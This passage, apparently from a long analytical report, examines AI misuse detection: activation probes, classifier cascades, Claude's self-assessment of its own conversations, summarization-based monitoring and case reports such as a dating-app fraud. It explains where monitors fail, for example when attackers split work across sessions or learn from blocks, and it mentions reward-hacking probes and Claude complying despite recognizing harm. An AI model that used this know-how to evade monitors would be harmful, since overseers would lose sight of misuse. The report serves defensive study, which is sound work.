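Here z is the raw score of a single token, and a positive value means harmful. In live use, the probe keeps a running average of these scores that gives recent tokens more weight, since this requires storing only one number. Like the rolling average in Google's probes, this smoothing helps keep one misread word from raising an alarm, which here would cut off a legitimate user's answer.

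The third choice addresses the problem that each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token before the rest exists. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would count the question as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for it toward 50%.

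Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by giving the most suspicious positions the most weight when they add up the probe's errors:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ), where the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange.

In a harmful exchange with smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight and each of the others about 0.1%. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for scoring the beginning as harmless, as long as it gives a high score when the harmful part arrives. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, the false spike would get 99.7% of the weight, and training would correct it strongly. McKenzie and colleagues used similar weights to combine token scores into one verdict, whereas here the weights apply to the training errors.

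On the stored attacks, smoothing and weighting each helped, and the combination worked best. By design, the combination also makes the probe poor at predicting whether an exchange will turn harmful. Training rewards a low score until harmful text appears, even if the exchange becomes harmful later. A low score at the end of the prompt therefore means only that nothing recognizably harmful has appeared so far.

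### One month of Claude traffic

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the complete system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.05% of traffic received a final score high enough for a refusal. The second stage thus filtered out more than 99% of the escalations, which is acceptable because an escalation doesn't interrupt anyone.

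The large classifier now processed 5.5% of the traffic instead of 10%, and the first stage used almost no compute, so total compute fell from about 43% to 5.5% of what running the large classifier on all traffic would take. This matches the eightfold reduction Anthropic measured.

The 0.05% flag rate puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate. Even if every flag was wrong, only about one harmless request in 2,000 was flagged, far fewer than the 1% that most of the probing studies allow. Because the traffic has no labels, the actual false-positive and true-positive rates are unknown. How many flags were correct depends on how much misuse there was. In a million requests, the system would flag 500. If one request in 10,000 was harmful and the system caught 80% of those, 80 of the 500 flags would be correct, or 16%. If one in 100,000 was harmful, the same catch rate would make only 8 correct.

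Cunningham, Wei and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with 0.38% for the first published version of Constitutional Classifiers. Their comparison of four systems that they built themselves is less flattering on this point, though not on cost:

| System | Computation (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
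| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe flagged slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The measurements come from different periods, so the difference may mean little. But on stored data, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so some increase would not be surprising. The probe clearly produced a very large saving at a similar flag rate.

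Such a low rate may not be achievable for other kinds of misuse. Google's probes target cyberattacks, which *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, a research digest, calls the more difficult domain, probably because harmful requests there look much like ordinary programming.

These rates also describe only the traffic that a monitor processes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on exchanges with contractors for 11 months. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had earlier reported that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes made a sound classifier useless during development. A monitor that is off flags nothing, so a low flag rate can't reveal that traffic is going unmonitored. The developer has to check separately that traffic from every product and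 account type goes through the monitor.

### What the probe contributes

For escalated exchanges, the system doesn't simply replace the probe's verdict with the text classifier's. It combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the threshold is 0. A harmless chemistry question that scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier gets a combined score of −0.7 and passes. A harmful exchange that scores 3 on the probe and −1 on the classifier gets a combined score of 1.2 and triggers a refusal, although the classifier alone would have let it through.

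Combining the probe with the text classifier helps only if the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers of different sizes, even though the probe had been trained on the same exchanges with labels from another text classifier.

A likely explanation is that the detectors use different information. Both text classifiers are small models trained to judge the same words. The probe uses the activations a larger model computes to write its answer, and wording that confuses a small model may not affect those activations in the same way.

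The probe and the text classifier together missed fewer of the stored attacks than either did alone. Anthropic tuned the weights for combining them on the same attacks, which somewhat inflates the measured gain, but equal weights did nearly as well. This is consistent with Karne's finding that most pairs of monitors tend to miss the same requests, because a probe and a text classifier can share many errors but still fewer than two text classifiers do.

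The red team attacked the whole system for an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants found the one vulnerability in the table after 30 hours of work, but they found no strategy that covered all eight questions. When an attempt failed, the overall result doesn't show whether Claude itself refused or the probe and the text classifier together stopped it.

Comparing this cascade with the earlier one, which had no probe, doesn't isolate the probe's effect either. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would have produced one or none almost half the time by chance. The earlier cascade also protected a different model, Claude Opus 4. To isolate the probe's effect, Anthropic would have to test otherwise identical systems with and without it against equally skilled attackers. So far, the only results for the probe alone come from stored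 attacks, whose creators were not responding to it.

Some attackers are also more capable than the people in a bounty program. No participant found a strategy against the earlier cascade that produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the program found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Asking the model afterward

One of the monitors from 2025 added a question about harm to the prompt and read the model's activations at the end of it. Anthropic now asks a similar question after the model's answer and has the model reply in words. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on live traffic, where Anthropic has used it since June.

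After each response, software adds a short instruction for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. Because each record includes both the judgment of harm and whether Claude refused, a developer can search for requests that Claude judged harmful but answered.

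The method takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. A separate text monitor would have to process the whole conversation again. The method adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is itself a language model given instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems. Self-assessment could catch a higher or lower share of actual misuse.

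An invented example shows how far agreement with the stronger classifier can be from the true detection rate. Suppose 1,000 conversations are really harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them plus 300 harmless ones. Self-assessment agrees with 780 of these 1,000 flags, or 78%. If the 780 include all 300 mistakes, and self-assessment catches none of the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, its true-positive rate is only 48%. If they include all 700 correct flags, and self-assessment also catches the 300 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, the rate is 100%. The measured false-positive rate is also unreliable, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm.

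Training may raise the agreement further. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned the task from assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that a second stage of training rewarded priority scores close to that model's. If the classifier in the test is Mythos Preview or a closely related model, part of the 78% agreement comes from Claude imitating it, including its mistakes.

Some other results in the news report are harder to explain that way. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, self-assessment still caught nearly as many such cases. Fomin found that probes usually do much worse on data from an unfamiliar source. But a large language model has already learned a lot about fraud, so the removed examples would have taught it more about the format of the task than about the subject. The share of conversations flagged also rose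 with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate.

### Can a misled model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026) objects in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that self-assessment relies on the same model, with the same conversation still in its context, to recognize that it should not have helped. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the user hasn't had a long conversation with it.

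This may work because judging whether a finished exchange was harmful is a different task from deciding whether to help, and the full answer is available by then. Mariaccia and colleagues found that general models often answered prompts that, when asked, they classified as harmful. They call this a lack of "metacognitive coherence" and suggest that simple additional checks could make some models much better at detecting misuse. Zhao and colleagues' experiments also support the idea, since the harm signal in the activations often remained when refusal failed.

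But Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken a model's recognition of harm as well as its refusal, and in Karne's tests every monitor did worse on the requests that the model answered. The 78% figure doesn't show how well monitoring works on answered requests, because it combines them with refused ones. Refusals are easy to flag, since a model that refused has already recognized the problem. To answer O'Shei's objection, we would need to know what share of the harmful conversations where Claude helped were flagged.

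A test that used a model's self-assessment to block attacks as they happened comes closer to live use. According to 凤凰网, blocking reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the successful attacks still worked. Part of the reason is that a block shows attackers which wording failed, so they can try another. The test therefore doesn't separate the model's failure to recognize misuse from the effect of this feedback.

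Anthropic instead runs self-assessment in the background, where users get no such feedback. Every night, software groups the flags by organization and passes accounts with several serious flags in one day to investigators. Grouping keeps the number of false alarms manageable. It also gives the model more than one chance to catch misuse, because a user who misleads it in one conversation may not succeed in the next.

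Some results from self-assessment don't depend on agreement with another classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic submitted evidence to the US clearinghouse for such cases. These successes show that self-assessment adds to Anthropic's other methods, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar customers it missed.

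### How much earlier a warning comes

A model's assessment of its own answer comes too late to prevent that answer. Monitors that run earlier can prevent it, but the earlier they run, the less evidence they have, so a developer would want to know how much time is gained by running them earlier.

Neither of Anthropic's two probe studies measures how much earlier a probe flags an attack than a monitor of the answer would. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested monitors on prompts only, with no later alarm for comparison, and so did Google in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. On its stored attacks, *Constitutional Classifiers++* counts an alarm at any point in the exchange as a success, whether it comes before the answer starts or near its end. Alfano and colleagues come closest. They found that most of their probe's flags on replayed attacks came before the answer began, but they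 don't report how long a monitor of the answer would have taken to flag the same attacks.

Activation monitors built for a different problem also leave the question open. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, an interpretability company that sells tools for examining models, describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. The company says a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating and that its probes can detect it in real time and at scale. This is a vendor's account of its own method, and it concerns misbehavior by the model, not by the user. To give early warning, the probes would also have to meet Fomin and colleagues' criterion and work before the model acts.

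A developer with an exchange classifier could measure the lead time with little extra work, because the classifier already scores the prompt alone before it scores the answer. For each harmful exchange, the developer would record where the score first crosses the threshold. Suppose that happens at the end of the prompt in 60 of 100 cases, and after a median of 200 tokens of the answer in the other 40. The prompt score would then give early warning of 60% of the misuse the classifier eventually catches. To measure what a prompt-only probe adds, the developer would run it on the other 40 and count how many it flags, with its threshold set so that false alarms don't increase.

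At 50 tokens per second, 200 tokens take four seconds. In a chat, the developer could gain the same four seconds by holding back the text until the classifier has processed it, but this would slow the answer for everyone. When the model works as an agent, 200 tokens are enough to write and run a command, and holding back text from the user doesn't undo the command's effects. Developers should therefore measure lead time in actions as well as seconds, and separately for each kind of product.

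## Case reports of misuse and what one request reveals about intent

Early warning is possible only if something in the exchange reveals the harmful purpose. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, single requests revealed very little about intent. Three cases, from fraud, military procurement and biology, show how much requests vary in what they reveal.

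### Three operations

A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although Claude played about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these profiles. They sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep chatting.

In each exchange, the studio asked Claude only to stay in character and answer a match. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. The fraud was in the advertising, which was not part of the exchange. The instructions did tell Claude never to disclose that it was automated, but a companion app whose customers know they are talking to a machine could include the same instruction.

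Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which resell access to Claude and hide who is using it. Anthropic often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse. Shared infrastructure, throwaway organizations, and accounts held by the studio's employees connected the exchanges.

In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. An early warning is meant to find this combination of a high signal and compliance. If it occurred in even one message in a thousand, there would have been more than 2,000 cases in two weeks, enough for a monitor that grouped them to detect the studio.

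In the second case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defense customers. Anthropic describes these requests as "individually mundane", and any purchasing department sends similar ones.

The manager also used the same account to have Claude write briefings for a director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anyone who read a briefing alongside the quote requests could see what the quotes were for. Anthropic reports that it detected violations of its usage policy and of its ban on use from Russia, but does not say which came first. The emails to suppliers gave a harmless purpose, so a reassuring explanation in a request is also weak evidence of intent.

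In the biology case, a single request was enough to start an investigation. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have given the chikungunya virus new or stronger properties. Such research can help vaccine developers but can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic looked further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but a military institute was going to do the work. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

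The classifier's alarm was a useful first clue here, but it showed only that the subject was risky. In another case, a customer of a different reseller spent about an hour using Claude to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the project focused on weakening the virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields where the same knowledge serves both harmless and harmful purposes.

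### The same question from a defender and an intruder

The thief and the security trainer who both ask for the fake bank email look the same to any probe, because the model computes its activations, a, only from the text it receives, x, and from its own fixed weights. For any purpose I that a user might have,

P(I | x, a) = P(I | x).

By the data processing inequality, a model's activations contain no information about a user's purpose beyond what is in the text. A probe can still outperform a weak text classifier, but not an ideal reader of the same text.

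Suppose 1,000 people send Claude exactly this question: "Our mail server still runs last year's version. Does the flaw announced on Monday affect it, and how serious is it?" 990 of them maintain the server they ask about, and 10 want to break into it. All 1,000 requests get the same score, so the probe flags either all of them, with a precision of 1%, or none. Within this group, the true-positive rate always equals the false-positive rate and the AUROC is 0.5, regardless of how much training data the probe has.

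The requests around the question may differ, however:

| | Defender | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier request | List the mail servers our company runs | List the mail servers of twelve unrelated companies |
| The question | Identical | Identical |
| Later request | Plan the update for Saturday night | Sort these customer records by value |

Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are intruders and the rest are defenders, and that 30% of the intruders and 1% of the defenders have asked about servers at several unrelated companies. A monitor that looks for this pattern flags 3 intruders and about 10 defenders, so the probability that a flagged person is an intruder rises from 1% to 23%. But most of the flagged people are still innocent, probably consultants who look after other companies' servers.

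A probe run while the model processes the prompt can use earlier requests only if the prompt includes them. The prompts in Google's escalating test conversations did, but prompts usually don't after someone starts a new session or switches accounts. This helps people who divide up their work. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the developer split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions. A group in Yemen designing guided weapons also spread its work across sessions so that no single one revealed the full purpose.

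Adding up probe scores over an account doesn't solve this problem. The odds of misuse rise with repeated flags, but a hundred quote requests with low scores produce no flags. In the procurement case, the evidence was the connection between requests, because the briefings showed what the purchases were for. To find that connection, a monitor has to store some of each request's content as well as its score.

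### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic built a monitor of this kind after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks the same in both cases, and only the overall pattern of use distinguishes the two.

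The system works in two stages. First, a language model condenses each request and answer, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that records the apparent intent and any real-world effects. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. If a user has 300 exchanges of 50,000 tokens each, the full record is 15 million tokens. Summaries of 300 tokens each reduce it to 90,000, which a model can read at once.

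The report assigns the user's activity to a harm tier and cites typical exchanges. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it suggests a violation, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others in case the cited ones are misleading. The model also has instructions to flag obvious harm not on its list, and it did so when users tried to buy ingredients for explosives.

Anthropic's staff checked summaries against the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an exchange was harmful. These figures apply only to the first stage. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole patterns highly reliable but give no figure.

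A summary can also be adequate for judging one exchange but omit what connects it to another. In the procurement case, "The user drafted a request for quotes" would be an accurate summary, but nobody could match it to the briefings without the product's name. Reports on single users miss operations that use many accounts, as the dating studio did. Anthropic's separate system, Clio, groups similar exchanges across users, but it gives a broad overview and does not examine individuals in depth.

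### Monitoring data that the customer keeps

Monitoring across requests requires storing them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic did not keep their conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an exception that began in June 2026. The company keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests.

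According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23, 2026. Conversations are stored in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

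When these systems find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case for the customer. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations. According to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The technology news site The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

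Stolen credentials are the best argument for this design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. In one of the September cases, intruders used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The victim's security team could have asked its staff whether they had sent those requests, which neither a classifier nor a probe can determine from the text.

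The design works less well if the customer is misusing the model. If the dating studio had been eligible, its own employees would have reviewed the flags. The biology platform sent its requests through a service with zero data retention to hide their content. Anthropic therefore has to decide carefully who is eligible, using evidence from outside the conversations. Its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

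### What a probe score could add

A developer could use a probe's scores to decide which exchanges in such a record deserve a longer summary. Although a report on past requests can't stop the current one, the developer could use it to lower the probe's threshold for an account with a suspicious history, so that the next doubtful request goes to a slower check first.

A developer could also keep the scores after deleting the text. The scores reveal far less than a transcript, but they are still sensitive if they show that someone keeps asking about a topic such as poisons.

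What the probe detects matters more than these uses. A general harm score would have added little in the dating or procurement cases, where most requests looked harmless. Probes for narrower behaviors, like the elements in GAVEL's rules, might have helped. One probe could detect when a persona denies being a machine, and another when a letter conceals who will receive the goods. Neither behavior proves misuse in one exchange, but a monitor could look for accounts where either is unusually common or appears alongside other such behaviors.

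After analyzing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic extended its probes to cover behavior typical of the most dangerous users. To measure the benefit of probe scores, a developer could summarize the same accounts with and without them and compare how many cases of misuse reviewers find in the same amount of time.

### Suspicion, storage and appeal

Monitoring affects people who have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Investigators had selected this group because it seemed risky, yet most of the work was harmless civilian science. Virologists and security consultants who keep attracting suspicion may stop asking useful questions.

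Storing conversations also creates a privacy risk, because they can leak and courts can demand them. Anthropic deletes retained data after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise or an automated system has flagged it. It may therefore keep the conversations of wrongly flagged users longer than those of other users. The new safeguards reduce this risk mainly for large organizations, since Anthropic already stores conversations from consumer plans.

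Anthropic replies that checking each request separately and then discarding it would miss the most sophisticated misuse. It adds that by default no employee can read the retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The company also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. These protections are reasonable, but users have to trust the company to apply them.

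To reduce mistaken suspicion, Anthropic wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programs for trusted users, much as its Cyber Verification Program does for security work. But verification favors people with an established employer over students and independent researchers, and having an employer doesn't guarantee good intentions. The scientists in the biology cases were affiliated with real institutions, and in the chikungunya case the institution was part of the concern.

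Human review is an intrusion, but it is also the main protection against a mistaken flag. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who looks at a flag can clear false positives. An appeal goes further because it lets the user supply facts that were never in the text. The consultant in the earlier example can show a contract with the twelve companies, which no analysis of the conversations would have uncovered. Users can appeal only if they learn that a decision against them was based on a flag. When the customer's own security team reviews flags, an employee also needs a way to contest one within the company, because they could lose their job over a mistake.

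### Misuse that nobody caught

Case reports can show that some misuse is invisible in single requests, but not how common such misuse is, because they contain only misuse that somebody noticed. Anthropic also warns that it picked the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". Crude attempts that a classifier stops at the first request may far outnumber the reported cases, and so may careful operations that no one has found.

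The sample also depends on how cases are discovered. Anthropic began investigating a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers, without which the operation might be missing from the report. The 832 banned accounts likewise include only users Anthropic detected, so probes trained on their behavior will be best at finding the kinds of users it can already catch.

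In its commentary *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, welcomes the evidence in the September report and advises readers neither to dismiss it nor to overreact. It is most encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse. But such a report includes only misuse that the company detected, so it is little evidence of what share the company detects. Disruption can also be brief, as when the operator of the biology platform regained access within days.

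Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models. This could mean that their stronger safeguards work or that misuse of them went unnoticed. One case provides some evidence for the first explanation. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used only older, weaker models, and Anthropic attributes this to the classifiers on its newer ones.

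A developer could estimate the share of misuse projects that investigators miss by planting test cases. Testers would harmlessly imitate misuse projects, dividing them into ordinary tasks across sessions and accounts, without telling the investigators which accounts were theirs. The share of planted projects the investigators found would be a true-positive rate for whole projects, at least for the kinds the testers thought of.
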